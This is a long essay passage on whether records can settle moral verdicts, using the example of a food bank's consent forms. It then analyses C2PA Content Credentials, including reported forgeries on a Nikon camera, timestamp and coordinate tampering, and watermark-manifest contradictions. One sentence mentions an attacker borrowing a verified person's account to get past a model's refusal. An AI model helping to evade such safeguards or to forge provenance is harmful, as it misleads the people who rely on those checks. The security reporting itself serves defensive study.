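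Even Dougherty, who argues that consent requires communication, gives more weight to the other person's state of mind, which is harder to record. Critics objected that he would have to treat a man whose partner was willing but too shy to say so like a man who knows that his partner is unwilling. He replies that both men act impermissibly, but that the second does something much worse because he also acts against his partner's will. He suggests that the law could create two offences, with the heavier penalty for acting without the other person's willingness.

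*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) describes a case in which a recording would mislead. A parent watching a security camera sees an estranged son about to take money from the parent's car. The parent can't reach him and doesn't want him to become a thief, so silently consents. The footage shows a man taking money without permission. Renzo argues that the son has not stolen it, although he has acted disrespectfully and perhaps wrongly.

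The parent can tell the police about the consent afterwards, but a parent who never consented and merely forgave the son the next day could give the same account, and the police could not tell the difference. Renzo admits that readers' intuitions about the case will vary, but argues that the power to consent exists to give people control over their own lives, and that they have more control if they can use it when nobody is listening.

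The best reply to the argument from inner conditions is that people routinely infer each other's states of mind, and a careful organisation can improve the evidence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients who signed felt they had no choice. The food bank asks someone who has no say over the parcels to talk to each client privately. 12 of the 20 admit that they felt pressured, and the food bank drops those 12 clients' pictures. Of the 988 clients who remain, 8 felt pressured, which reduces the share from 2% to about 0.8%. A second interview might find few of those 8, because whatever kept them quiet the first time may do so again.

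Certification is impossible for the same reason. Only the client can vouch for her own willingness, and a person who can be pressed into signing a form can also be pressed into ticking a box that says "I sign this freely". This is a sound argument against treating a form as proof of valid consent, but it gives no reason to ignore the form or to stop looking for better evidence.

### Showing that nothing cancels the permission

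Before it clears the picture, the AI system also has to consider whether anything cancels the client's permission. Jonathan Dancy explains why this is difficult. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, which denies that moral judgement depends on general principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy considers the principle that a promise is always a reason to do what one promised. The principle fails if the promised act is immoral or if someone extracted the promise by duress, so its defender adds a condition to exclude each case. Dancy says this process has no obvious stopping point.

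He calls freedom from duress an enabling condition. It is not itself a reason to keep the promise, but without it the promise would not be a reason either. A defeater cancels a reason that would otherwise hold. For instance, the fact that a remark is funny is normally a reason to make it, but may not be one if the remark is also offensive. Evidence has defeaters too. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. A single missing fact can therefore reverse what the evidence supports.

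A list of possible defeaters may be incomplete, and so may the list of events that someone checks for them. The food bank's log has three entries: the client signed in June, the photographer delivered the picture in July, and the designer placed it on the leaflet in August. All three would still be true if the client had also rung the office in July and withdrawn her permission, and the volunteer who answered had forgotten to log the call. The entries therefore can't logically imply that she never withdrew it.

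Bertrand Russell drew a general conclusion from examples like this. Armstrong quotes him in *General truths* as saying that once you have listed every atomic fact in the world, it is a further fact that there are no others. Armstrong calls such facts "totality states of affairs" and uses them to explain what makes negative truths true. Both men relied on the argument, set out in *General and Particular*, that particular truths do not entail general ones. Philosophers disagree about whether the world contains totality facts in addition to ordinary ones, but the food bank has the same difficulty either way, because the three entries don't rule out the phone call.

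The food bank could add a fourth entry saying "Nothing else relevant happened." If that entry is true, it follows from the log that the client never withdrew. Totality facts can therefore be recorded, in the sense that anyone can write one down. But they are hard to certify, because whoever signed the entry would need to know about every call and corridor conversation.

In some settings a rule can solve this. A company might decide that permission to test its servers lasts until someone enters a withdrawal in a register. An empty register then guarantees that permission has not been withdrawn, because withdrawing it requires an entry. The food bank could adopt a similar rule for release forms, but it would settle only the procedure. If the client had told a volunteer to stop, printing her picture would still be wrong, even though she had used the wrong channel.

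Even where no rule applies, clean checks make it more likely that permission is valid. Suppose permission can fail in 20 known ways, each with an independent 1% chance, and the food bank's checks detect each failure 90% of the time. The chance of at least one failure is about 18% before any checks and about 2% if every check comes back clean. But if permission can also fail in five ways that nobody thought to check, each with a 1% chance, the chance of failure after clean checks is about 7%, mostly because of those five.

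Some generalists, who think morality rests on principles, deny that there are endless kinds of defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports their argument that people could not reliably judge new cases unless a finite number of enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. If these generalists are right, a long enough checklist could in principle name every kind of defeater, but it would still not show that a particular defeater was absent on a particular day.

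Dancy has a more effective reply. He thinks the growing list of conditions produces a guarantee that a reason is present, and he asks why anyone needs that guarantee. A promise can be a good reason to act even if nobody has listed everything that might have cancelled it. On a related view, some facts have a default status. Pain, for example, is bad by default, so an explanation is needed only when it isn't bad. A signed form could have a similar status as evidence, so that the food bank may rely on it unless something suggests a problem.

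The argument from absences therefore rules out proof that nothing is wrong, but honest people rarely have such proof anyway. The argument matters most for automated approval, where a system may report "no problems found" and users may take this to mean "no problems exist".

### What happens afterwards

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe a judgement that changes twice. We learn that someone broke a promise, and we think the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we think the act was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we again think it was wrong. A full record made at the time might have included the need to save a life, but not the later deaths, because they had not yet happened.

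The same may be true of the leaflet. In October, a violent former partner of the client recognises her and the street behind her, and finds out where she collects her food. No record available in August could have included this.

Intentions can also change after they are recorded. The food bank may have sincerely told the client in June that it would use the picture only for the autumn appeal, then decided in January to put it on a billboard. An accurate record shows what someone intended on a given day, but the judgement often concerns what they will do later. The client's willingness can change too. If 1% of clients who are still willing change their minds each month, about 11% will have done so after a year.

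This argument is much weaker once we distinguish standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which people use to decide what to do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. "Buy low and sell high" is a standard for success on the stock market, but it doesn't help someone choose shares, who would do better to hold a varied portfolio. By the standards of some moral theories, the October encounter affects whether the leaflet was wrong. The food bank couldn't have used that encounter to guide its decision in August, but it could have considered the risk of one and asked the client whether she was hiding from anyone.

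Records cannot include what will happen after a decision, but people cannot know it either, so this is a poor reason to trust records less than human judges. The more useful lesson is that old permissions may be out of date. If the food bank asks the client again before each new use, it has to worry only about changes of mind since they last spoke.

### Promises and histories that nobody wrote down

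The release form allows the food bank to use the client's picture "for any purpose". Before she signed, the photographer told her it would hang only in the hall. Most people would think he had made her a promise and the food bank should honour it or ask her again. The AI system has only the form, which allows the food bank to use the picture elsewhere without asking her.

A permission can also be on record without being available to the person who needs it. Renzo mentions an email that gives permission but ends up in the recipient's spam filter. The permission doesn't yet exist if consent requires the recipient to understand the message, but it does if consent requires only an attempt to communicate or a state of mind. Someone who later finds the email on the server will know exactly what the sender wrote but may still not know whether the recipient had permission.

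The obvious reply is that people could record more. The photographer could have written his promise on the form, and a careful organisation would train him to do that. A spoken promise can be recorded, unlike the client's state of mind.

Making a record sometimes changes the thing being recorded. Suppose a friend promises to look after your children if you fall ill. If you ask her to sign a statement, she may reasonably conclude that you don't trust her. Some promises between friends are valuable partly because neither person would think of asking for proof. A rule that ignored unwritten promises would miss many of those that matter most to people.

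The other difficulty is that every register, account history and chain of manifests has a starting point, and some events happened before it. The food bank's file on the client begins on the day she first came in, so any entry about her leaving a violent home records what she told a volunteer. The violence, like the earlier theft of the bicycle, could have been recorded when it happened, but it can now only be inferred from testimony and other traces.

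This is probably the most common reason records mislead in everyday life, but it is the weakest of the arguments in principle, because people can narrow the gap whenever they think doing so is worthwhile.

### Whether a full description shows what matters

Suppose the AI system has all of these facts, and the client did consent freely to the leaflet. Printing the picture might still be wrong if it demeans her. It shows her standing in a queue with her eyes lowered, holding a carrier bag. Even a description of every pixel would not settle whether the picture is demeaning, or which details bear on the question.

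John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that a kind person recognises what a situation requires through a reliable sensitivity, which he compared to perception. Such a person needn't be able to state a rule, or even have the concept of kindness. In 1981 he added that, even if value supervenes on descriptive facts, the things an evaluative word applies to may have nothing in common that can be expressed without evaluative language. Someone who didn't already understand the word could then study a long list of examples and still be unable to apply it to new cases. Simon Blackburn called this idea "shapelessness".

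*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) describes an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice what they have in common and still not know why anyone calls them pious.

If evaluative concepts are shapeless, nobody can design a form whose descriptive fields together determine whether something is "demeaning". Adding permission fields to a manifest would not help, because no list of further facts would supply the missing understanding of which facts matter.

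Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that people learn words such as "kind" or "game" from a limited number of examples and then apply them correctly to new cases. They think the best explanation is that the learner has picked up something the cases share. The shared feature can be complicated. The first game may share feature F1 with the second, the second may share F2 with the third, and the third may share F3 with the fourth. Even if none of these features is common to all four games, the games still share the feature of having F1 or F2 or F3. They add that words apply to things because of how the things are, and that it would be incredible for people to apply the word "right" so consistently if right actions had no pattern at the descriptive level.

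Tsu answers that people can learn a word without finding a feature common to everything it covers. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people took longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which suggests that they learn typical examples and judge other cases by them. People may instead learn defaults, such as "birds fly", and a sense of when the defaults fail. People also consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Tsu also complains that nobody has stated the supposed common feature, even for games.

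These answers show that the argument from learning is inconclusive, but they don't establish shapelessness, and Tsu says he offers only a limited defence. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, finds no direct argument for the thesis in the literature. On his reading, McDowell wanted only to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen also argues that many ordinary words, perhaps including "pain" and "belief", may be shapeless in the same sense, so we would learn nothing special about value from its shapelessness. The fact that good people easily see what to do is not decisive either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules.

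Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that the thesis requires a radical form of particularism. Anyone who uses the thesis to show the limits of records therefore has to defend a controversial view of morality as a whole.

The dispute matters less for AI systems than it first appears. Software that follows a fixed checklist needs someone to state the pattern in advance, so it would fail if the pattern were shapeless and probably also if it were extremely complicated. A model that learns from examples doesn't need the pattern stated, and could in principle learn either the complicated feature that Jackson, Pettit and Smith believe in or the typical examples and defaults that Tsu prefers. McDowell's account gives more reason for doubt, because he thinks people can apply evaluative words to new cases only if they share a way of life, including what they find funny, outrageous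 or worth forgiving. Whether a model trained on human writing shares enough of this depends on the model, and no theory of evaluative words can settle it.

The argument from interpretation is therefore a strong objection to reducing value to a fixed set of fields, but it doesn't show that a rich description would leave out the deciding facts. If supervenience holds, a complete description of a demeaning picture and its setting must differ somewhere from that of a respectful one, even if only a competent judge can tell which difference matters.

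### How people judge without these facts

One reply to the whole position is that human judges lack these facts too. A picture editor can't read the client's mind, prove that she never rang the office, or foresee that a man will recognise her in October. Editors still decide which pictures to print, and we don't conclude that doing so is irresponsible.

They manage partly by trust. An editor who has worked with a photographer for years relies on his word that the client was willing. His word is evidence because he knows the editor will hold him responsible if it is false. They also ask questions. The editor can ring the client, hear her hesitate, and ask whether something is bothering her. Unlike a form, which contains only the questions its designer thought of, a conversation can turn to something nobody expected, such as the former partner. The call therefore helps with the unlisted ways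 permission can fail, which accounted for most of the remaining risk in the earlier example.

People also correct their mistakes. The verdict on the broken promise changed twice as new facts came in, but nobody would call the first two judgements careless because of that. Our moral practices already allow for such errors. Renzo argues that full consent requires the other person to be sensitive to the consenter's state of mind. Without that sensitivity, the consent is defective and can create a duty to apologise, explain or compensate. Particularists think experience improves judgement without supplying rules. For example, an editor who once printed a picture that its subject regretted learns what sort of thing to look out for next time.

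This reply refutes any demand that a system have all the deciding facts before it may judge. But it helps AI systems only as far as they can use the same methods. A chatbot can ask questions, but it usually hears only from the person making the request, and here the client has the answer. The chatbot can't ring her, but it can tell the food bank to ring her before printing.

An AI system's mistakes are harder to correct than an editor's, because an editor may meet the client again, while the system may get no report of what happened after its answer. A client who was too frightened to refuse may also be too frightened to complain, so her case will look like a success. If thousands of charities use the same system, it can repeat the same mistake for all of them before anyone notices.

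Correction also works only when someone can undo the mistake. If the food bank wrongly holds the picture back, it can print it next month, but it cannot recall 20,000 leaflets it has already posted.

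## Which value-relevant facts content credentials state

People can forge or strip a Content Credential. Even when every signature is sound and every signer honest, the manifest helps with a judgement only if its fields contain the fact that the judgement depends on, or at least good evidence of it.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists questions that credentials should help people answer quickly, such as who created a file, whether they used AI, and whether anyone edited it. A picture editor may also want to know whether the photographer staged the scene and whether the people in it agreed to appear.

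### What the fields contain

A valid manifest can be nearly empty, because only the actions assertion and the hash are required.

The actions assertion begins with either "created" or "opened", and software can then add entries such as cropping, resizing, translation or publication. Since version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA has recommended that the list also indicate whether it includes every action. Editing software is better able than the food bank in the previous section to certify that nothing else happened, because it made the edits itself, but it can record only what it did to the file.

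For newly created content, the actions assertion also gives the source type, using a code from a list that IPTC maintains. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* reproduces the list. One code means that a digital camera captured the picture from real life. Others cover scanned negatives, screen captures, art that a person made without generative tools, and the output of a trained AI model. Several codes cover composites, including one for pictures that mix AI-generated parts with other material.

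If an ingredient, such as one of the pictures in a collage, has no manifest of its own, the validator reports its provenance as unknown.

Cameras can add the lens, the shutter speed, the coordinates and the time on the camera's clock. Publishers can add the creator's name, a credit line, usage terms and the names of the people shown. The Initiative's sample record describes a woman in front of the Golden Gate Bridge and includes the terms "Not for online publication. Germany OUT". Those terms cover what the picture agency's customers may do but don't show what the woman agreed to. IPTC's photo metadata standard has a field for the status of model releases, the forms in which people agree to the use of their likeness. Publishers can include this field, but it gives only a summary, such as "unlimited" or "limited or incomplete".

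The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) maintains two further assertions, one of which concerns identity. The group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets a person or organisation sign a chosen list of assertions together with the file's hash. For example, a photographer can sign the capture details and her editor can sign the crop. The group advises readers to treat a signature as a sign that the named person authorised the work or took an active part in making it. It warns against treating the signature as a claim of ownership, because people often transfer ownership outside the digital world.

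The other CAWG assertion, which C2PA dropped from its core standard in January 2024, records whether a work may be used with AI. It covers data mining, training generative models, training other models, and inference, which means giving the work to a trained model as input. For each use, the owner can grant permission, refuse it or set conditions. An owner can therefore refuse to let a model take a picture as input, even though the model has to do so to check whether the picture is deceptive.

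### Statements the signer does not vouch for

Even an honest signer vouches for only some of the assertions in a content credential. C2PA lists the signer's own statements as created assertions and lists information from elsewhere, such as older metadata or a caption someone types into a form, as gathered assertions. The signature protects gathered assertions from later changes, but C2PA does not attribute them to the signer.

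Whether a signer is responsible for the accuracy of information in a file depends on where that information is recorded. If coordinates appear only in the file's ordinary metadata, the signer is not responsible for their accuracy, even when the hash covers them. If the signer copies them into a created assertion, it asserts that they are correct.

Software settings also affect what the signer vouches for. By default, the Content Authenticity Initiative's free software treats only the hash as created and everything else as gathered. The Initiative tells developers to change this so that edits made by their own program count as created. If they don't, the signer vouches only that the record belongs to the file. A manifest can therefore contain false statements even if its signers are honest, because some of its claims may come from people who signed nothing.

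### Seven verdicts and the nearest fields

The table compares seven verdicts about pictures with the fields that come closest to settling them, assuming all of those fields are filled in truthfully.

| Verdict | Deciding fact | Nearest fields | Status of the deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by AI | What produced the picture | Source type | Stated |
| Forged | Whether the supposed maker really made it | Creator, identity assertion | Evidence only |
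| Plagiarised | Whether someone passed off another person's work as their own | Ingredients, creator | Evidence only |
| Fairly credited | Who contributed what, and what credit each deserves | Credit line, identity assertions | Evidence only |
| Deceptive | What viewers will believe, and whether it is true | Source type, edits, time, place | Evidence only |
| Unlawfully obtained | Which law applied, and who had permission | Time, place | Evidence only, usually weak |
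| Taken without consent | Whether the subject agreed | Model release status | Absent from C2PA's own assertions; evidence only if a publisher adds a release status |

The source type settles whether a picture was AI-generated because the software that generated it can record that fact. But the code for a partly AI-generated composite applies whether a photographer used AI to fill in a scratch or to add a crowd. The list of actions may show more, but the viewer still has to decide whether the change matters.

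A forged work is harder to identify from content credentials. Under CAWG's definition, the head of a studio could properly sign a picture that an assistant made, because the head authorised it. If the picture shows a physical object, the fields describe the picture rather than the object. A dealer who photographs a forged El Greco with her phone gets a truthful manifest for the photograph, so an AI system checking the sale listing would learn which phone took the picture but not who painted the canvas.

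An ingredient can be good evidence of copying. If a designer imports another artist's drawing, the software can list it as an ingredient. But a designer who redraws it by hand leaves no ingredient, and one who imports it may have a licence. Credit raises a similar problem. In one of the Creator Assertions Working Group's examples, a musician signs her recordings to help prove her contribution when other artists sample them. People could still disagree about how prominently her name should appear.

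Coordinates inside a military base suggest that a picture was obtained unlawfully, unless the photographer had a pass. If a thief copies a private photograph from someone's phone, the manifest does not change, so it does not record the theft.

### Three pictures with valid manifests

Exposing false captions on genuine photos is one of the best uses of content credentials. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street in March 2024, and two years later someone reposts it with the caption "this morning". If the manifest is still attached and includes the capture time, which is an optional field, a person or an AI system can see that the caption is false.

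Captions can also be wrong about what happened. The picture shows six people on a roof, and a second caption claims that the fire service abandoned them, but a crew reached them eight minutes after the photographer left. The credentials correctly record the time, place, camera and edits, and none of these contradicts the caption. The photographer could have added the rescue to the description if she had heard about it, but that would be her report rather than something her camera measured.

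A photographer covering a flood might ask a man whose house is dry to wade through the water carrying a child's toy. The camera would record the photo as a capture from real life, which is correct because the man did walk through the water. IPTC's list of digital source types has no code for a staged scene. Adding one would not settle whether the picture is deceptive, because portrait photographers pose people all the time and nobody objects unless they present the result as candid.

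The evidence that a photograph was staged may be in frames the photographer didn't publish, such as other shots of the same man repeating the same walk. C2PA allows a single manifest to cover a collection of files, so a news agency could ask its photographers to submit the whole shoot. That would make this kind of staging harder to hide, though a careful photographer could rehearse the scene before taking the camera out.

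The third picture comes from a women's refuge. A visitor promises the staff that he will take no photographs, then photographs a resident in the garden. The manifest gives the correct time and camera, and he truthfully signs an identity assertion as the person who took the picture. The record could have been exactly the same if the staff and the resident had asked him to take it, so even an AI system that receives the full manifest could not tell the two photographs apart.

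Adding more detail to the record would make the photograph more dangerous for the resident, because the coordinates would reveal where the refuge is and the field for people shown could contain her name. The record would still not include the promise.

### The history of a file and the history of an event

All three pictures have this difficulty because a manifest records what happened to a file. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Tencent, represents the history of an image or video as the sequence of operations that produced and circulated it, *H* = (*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ). For a photograph, *o*₁ is the capture, and the later operations might be a crop, an export and an upload. A manifest records some or all of these operations.

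The request to the man with the dry house and the promise to the refuge both came before *o*₁. The fire crew arrived after *o*₁ but did nothing to the file. A perfect record of *H* would therefore leave out all three facts. Jia and colleagues conclude that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the depicted event happened.

This also explains why "stated" appears in only one row of the table. An AI-generated picture doesn't record a scene in front of a camera, so the file's history covers most of how the picture came about. A photograph's file history begins when the shutter opens, after much of what makes the picture honest or decent has already happened.

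C2PA's vocabulary makes the two histories easy to confuse. Its glossary defines authenticity in terms of facts that software can confirm have not been tampered with. In ordinary speech, calling a photograph of a rescue authentic also implies that the rescue happened. A reader who sees "authentic" on a label may reasonably assume the ordinary meaning.

A file's history is still useful evidence about an event. If the list of edits is complete and contains only a crop, nobody used the editing software to paste six people onto the roof. Jia and colleagues recommend keeping claims about origin, factual truth, attribution and authorisation separate. After seeing the roof picture's manifest, an AI system that followed this advice would become more confident about the picture's origin but would still treat the caption about the fire service as unconfirmed.

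### Adding consent or commission terms

Supporters of Content Credentials can reply that these facts are missing only because nobody has added fields for them. C2PA designed its format so that anyone can define a custom assertion under their own internet domain name, without asking permission, and put almost any data in it. One assertion could record the terms on which a magazine commissioned a portrait, and another could record that the sitter agreed to its publication until a certain date. People can already use CAWG's assertion on AI training to attach machine-readable permissions to a file.

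A consent assertion would have to be specific. Jia and colleagues argue that a claim about rights should name the person affected, the protected material, what someone did with it, at what stage, and in what institutional setting. They add that a licence matters only if it covers the operation in question. An entry reading only "consent: yes" would not show whether a woman who agreed to appear in a gallery had also agreed to appear in an advertisement. The added detail could stay private, since C2PA describes how a company could encrypt a custom assertion so that only people with the key can read it.

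One objection is that each new field would add a statement by someone with an interest in the answer. A photographer selling a portrait wants buyers to believe that the sitter agreed, and the software's signature would not make him impartial.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 portraits lack consent and that photographers fill in the consent field themselves. They might tick "yes" for 882 of the 900 portraits with consent and 90 of the 100 without it. About 9.3% of the ticked portraits would then lack consent, barely less than the 10% among all 1,000.

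A consent entry is much more informative when the sitter signs it herself, which CAWG's identity assertion allows. Suppose that 540 of the 900 willing sitters sign, along with 3 of the 100 unwilling ones, who give in to pressure. Only about 0.6% of the signed portraits then lack consent, but the share among unsigned portraits rises to about 21%. The photographers of the 360 willing sitters who didn't sign therefore look worse.

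An interested party's statement can still be useful. A seller who labels his picture AI-generated, when he could have charged more for a photograph, is probably telling the truth. A signed statement also helps other people hold its maker accountable. If a photographer states that a sitter consented and she denies it, she can use his statement in a complaint.

Keeping a consent record up to date is harder. Nobody can alter an assertion once it is signed, although a later manifest can redact it or add a new one. If the sitter changes her mind, copies already in circulation will still show her agreement. Version 2.3 allows a manifest to link to outside material without a hash, so the link could lead to a page showing her current wishes, but whoever controls that page could rewrite it. A link with a hash would expose any rewriting, but a genuine update to the page would also fail the hash check.

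Custom fields also need software that can interpret them. C2PA tells developers that validators should handle data they don't recognise, which may mean ignoring it. A consent assertion defined by one picture agency would be of little use to an AI system at another company until the two companies agreed on its meaning. CAWG has reached that kind of agreement for AI training, which concerns what the owner allows. Consent involves more people, since a group photograph may have twenty subjects who agreed to different things.

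### How museums and courts question a record

Museums and courts have relied on records of origin for much longer, and they expect people to question those records. A museum's provenance file for a painting might list its owners since 1780, supported by invoices, letters and auction catalogues. If the list reads "private collection, Paris, until 1946", a researcher will want to know who the collector was and how the painting left the collection. Researchers pay particular attention to gaps between 1933 and 1945 because of Nazi looting and forced sales. They may look for dealers' labels on the back of the canvas or contact the family of an earlier owner, whose account may differ from the file.

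A court's chain of custody resembles a manifest more closely. Each person who handles a piece of evidence signs for it, so the log shows where it has been since the police collected it. The log can show that nobody swapped a photograph on its way to court, but not that the photograph gives a fair picture of the scene, so the court may also hear from someone who was there. The opposing lawyer can ask this witness what was outside the frame, and ask a police officer where the evidence was during a two-hour gap in the log.

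A validator can report that the flood photograph came from a certain model of camera, but this leaves nobody to question about the scene, because the manufacturer that certified the camera does not know who asked the man to wade through the water. An identity assertion helps because it names somebody who might know. The photographer could still lie, but he would have to answer a direct question, and the man he photographed could contradict him.

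Jia and colleagues similarly propose that, in disputes over rights, a rights record should include any relevant permissions, the known sources of error and a procedure through which the other party can respond. They also think weak evidence may justify an investigation or a notice, while stronger sanctions require a reproducible connection to the matter in dispute and a chance to reply. By that standard, the manifest of the refuge photograph gives a platform no grounds to punish the visitor, but a complaint from the resident would give it a reason to ask the visitor whether he had permission.

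A museum may spend months on one painting, but nobody can do that for every picture posted online. Museums and courts also make mistakes, sometimes because a witness lies or because everyone who knew the truth has died. It would be more practical to check most manifests automatically and question people only when the stakes are high or someone objects. That would still miss cases like the refuge photograph if the resident never finds out it exists.

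## Whether the records can be forged, removed or borrowed

People attack records whenever they can gain from it, although the previous section assumed that every signature was sound and every signer honest. Someone with a generated picture of a flood wants to attach a camera's credential to it, someone whose picture has an AI label wants to remove it, and an attacker whom OpenAI's ordinary model refuses wants to use the account of a person who has passed the checks.

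### Five security goals

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Enis Golaszewski and ten colleagues, calls itself the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The team includes a researcher from the US National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz, a prominent critic of the standard. The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme. It also used formal methods, which test mathematically whether a protocol guarantees what its designers intended. The full analysis is a preprint.

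C2PA claims to meet only the first two of the five goals in the table. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that any such system needs the other three as well.

| Goal | What it requires | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the credential | Validators accept signatures from keys known to be compromised |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the protected part of the file | The same failure defeats this goal |
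| Timestamp agreement | The camera and the validator agree on the time of signing | People can replace timestamps without detection |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same rules and trust lists reach the same verdict | Conforming validators contradict one another |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect changes anywhere in the file | Some parts of a file can change without detection |

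C2PA never promised the last three, but readers are likely to assume them. For example, someone who sees a date beside a photograph will not expect that a stranger could have changed the date.

Both of C2PA's goals fail when somebody gains control of a signing key. The certificate authority can then revoke the key's certificate to warn everyone to stop trusting it. But C2PA makes the check for revocation optional, for privacy reasons, and many validators don't perform it properly, so whoever controls the key can go on signing false manifests that look valid. Golaszewski and colleagues criticize how C2PA has assembled the underlying cryptography, not the cryptography itself.

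The timestamp problem has a different cause, which is that nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the present time, so the obvious danger is that an old picture's signature will look recent. A signed capture time would reveal the discrepancy, but that field is optional.

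C2PA also lets a manifest exclude some bytes from the hash, so that a photographer can later remove a sensitive detail such as a location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's coordinates in this unprotected part. The team changed the coordinates in one of the phone's photographs, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. An AI system that uses a photograph's coordinates to test a caption therefore needs to check whether the hash covers them.

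### The Nikon Z6 III

Revocation became a practical problem for Nikon within weeks of launching its signing service. On 27 August 2025, it released firmware that let its Z6 III sign pictures, a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned the camera, soon found that in multiple-exposure mode it would sign a file containing a picture from a camera without credentials. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September. It suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

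The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing, as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Over the following weeks, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the signed file was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, whereas his first attempt had used a photograph of a screen.

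Nikon then told its users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. It wrote that credentials already attached to their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This was the right response to the forgeries, but it also invalidated the credentials on genuine pictures by the service's earliest users.

Many validators went on accepting the forgeries because the available tools didn't check for revocation by default, although C2PA's software could. When Horshack forced the check, his forged pictures failed it. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other validation sites still accepted the fakes.

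Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, who tested a forged Nikon picture again months later. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, and another conforming validator reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation.

### C2PA's position and the newer versions

C2PA had partly defended its policy before the study appeared, in its security guidance for version 2.0. There, C2PA explains that signing software can obtain a certificate's revocation status when it signs, so that each viewer doesn't have to check it later. It also holds that validators can accept a manifest indefinitely, even if its certificate later expires or the authority revokes it. This is meant to protect honest archives, since a genuine photograph from 2025 is still genuine after its certificate expires in 2026.

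This policy would not have caught the problem in the Nikon case. The certificate was in good standing when the camera signed the pug image, so a status check from that moment would have found nothing wrong. The policy also relies on the signing date, which the study found people can change.

Genuine records can also fail validation. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

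C2PA version 2.3, published in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated several of the team's suggestions, but the team says that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of its concerns. Young and colleagues write that C2PA's conformance programme now defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates, while Golaszewski and colleagues complain that it sets no security requirements for validators and relies largely on what companies report about themselves. Both accounts can be true, because the levels apply to products that sign pictures and the complaint is mostly about the software that checks them.

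The highest security level doesn't rule out forgery either. Google (2025) acknowledges that any claim its phones sign is only as secure as the app and the operating system. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that a validator accepts as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app, which has the highest rating C2PA currently defines. Anyone can run the image through the validator, but the claim that Google can't realistically repair the phones people already own is Buchanan's own assessment.

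### Valid manifests on AI-generated pictures

A forger doesn't need to break into a camera if ordinary software will sign an incomplete history. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a manifest omits a picture's AI origin but an invisible watermark in its pixels reveals it.

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and made seven test sets of 500 from them. One set had neither a watermark nor a manifest, one had only the watermark, and one had the watermark and an accurate manifest that named the model. The other four had the watermark and a manifest that recorded an edit in a photo program but did not mention AI. In three of those four sets, the researchers had first compressed the images, cropped them or imitated the effect of a screenshot.

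The Content Authenticity Initiative's public validator displayed an image with the misleading manifest as a human edit because it couldn't check for the watermark. The researchers' joint check reads both records and flags any image whose valid manifest doesn't disclose AI but whose watermark does. It classified all 3,500 images correctly.

Watermarked images were fairly easy to tell from unmarked ones. The watermark has 256 bits, and the detector reports a watermark if it reads more than three-quarters of them (192) correctly. On an unmarked image it should get about half (128) right by chance. If the bits are independent, the standard deviation is √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8, so the threshold is eight standard deviations above the chance average. Even after the edits, the detector read at least 90% of the bits correctly in every watermarked image.

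The perfect score applies to one strong watermark that the researchers had added themselves. If a generator adds no watermark, or someone removes it, the misleading manifest is the only evidence left and the joint check finds no conflict. The test also included no genuine photographs, so it couldn't measure how often the check would wrongly flag one.

The signatures were less convincing than "valid" suggests, because the researchers had issued the signing certificate themselves and the validator warned that it didn't recognise the issuer. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that C2PA requires validators to check certificates against its official trust list, which had only 26 entries when he wrote. Nemecek and colleagues reply that a trusted certificate would remove the warning but not the contradiction. That is plausible, but they didn't get a trusted program to sign the misleading manifest.

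They also say that C2PA lets signers omit the AI origin, which is only partly right. Under the rules described earlier, a list of actions must begin with "created" or "opened", and a "created" entry must give the source type. The misleading manifest the researchers print contains only an "edited" entry, so a program that followed those rules wouldn't produce it.

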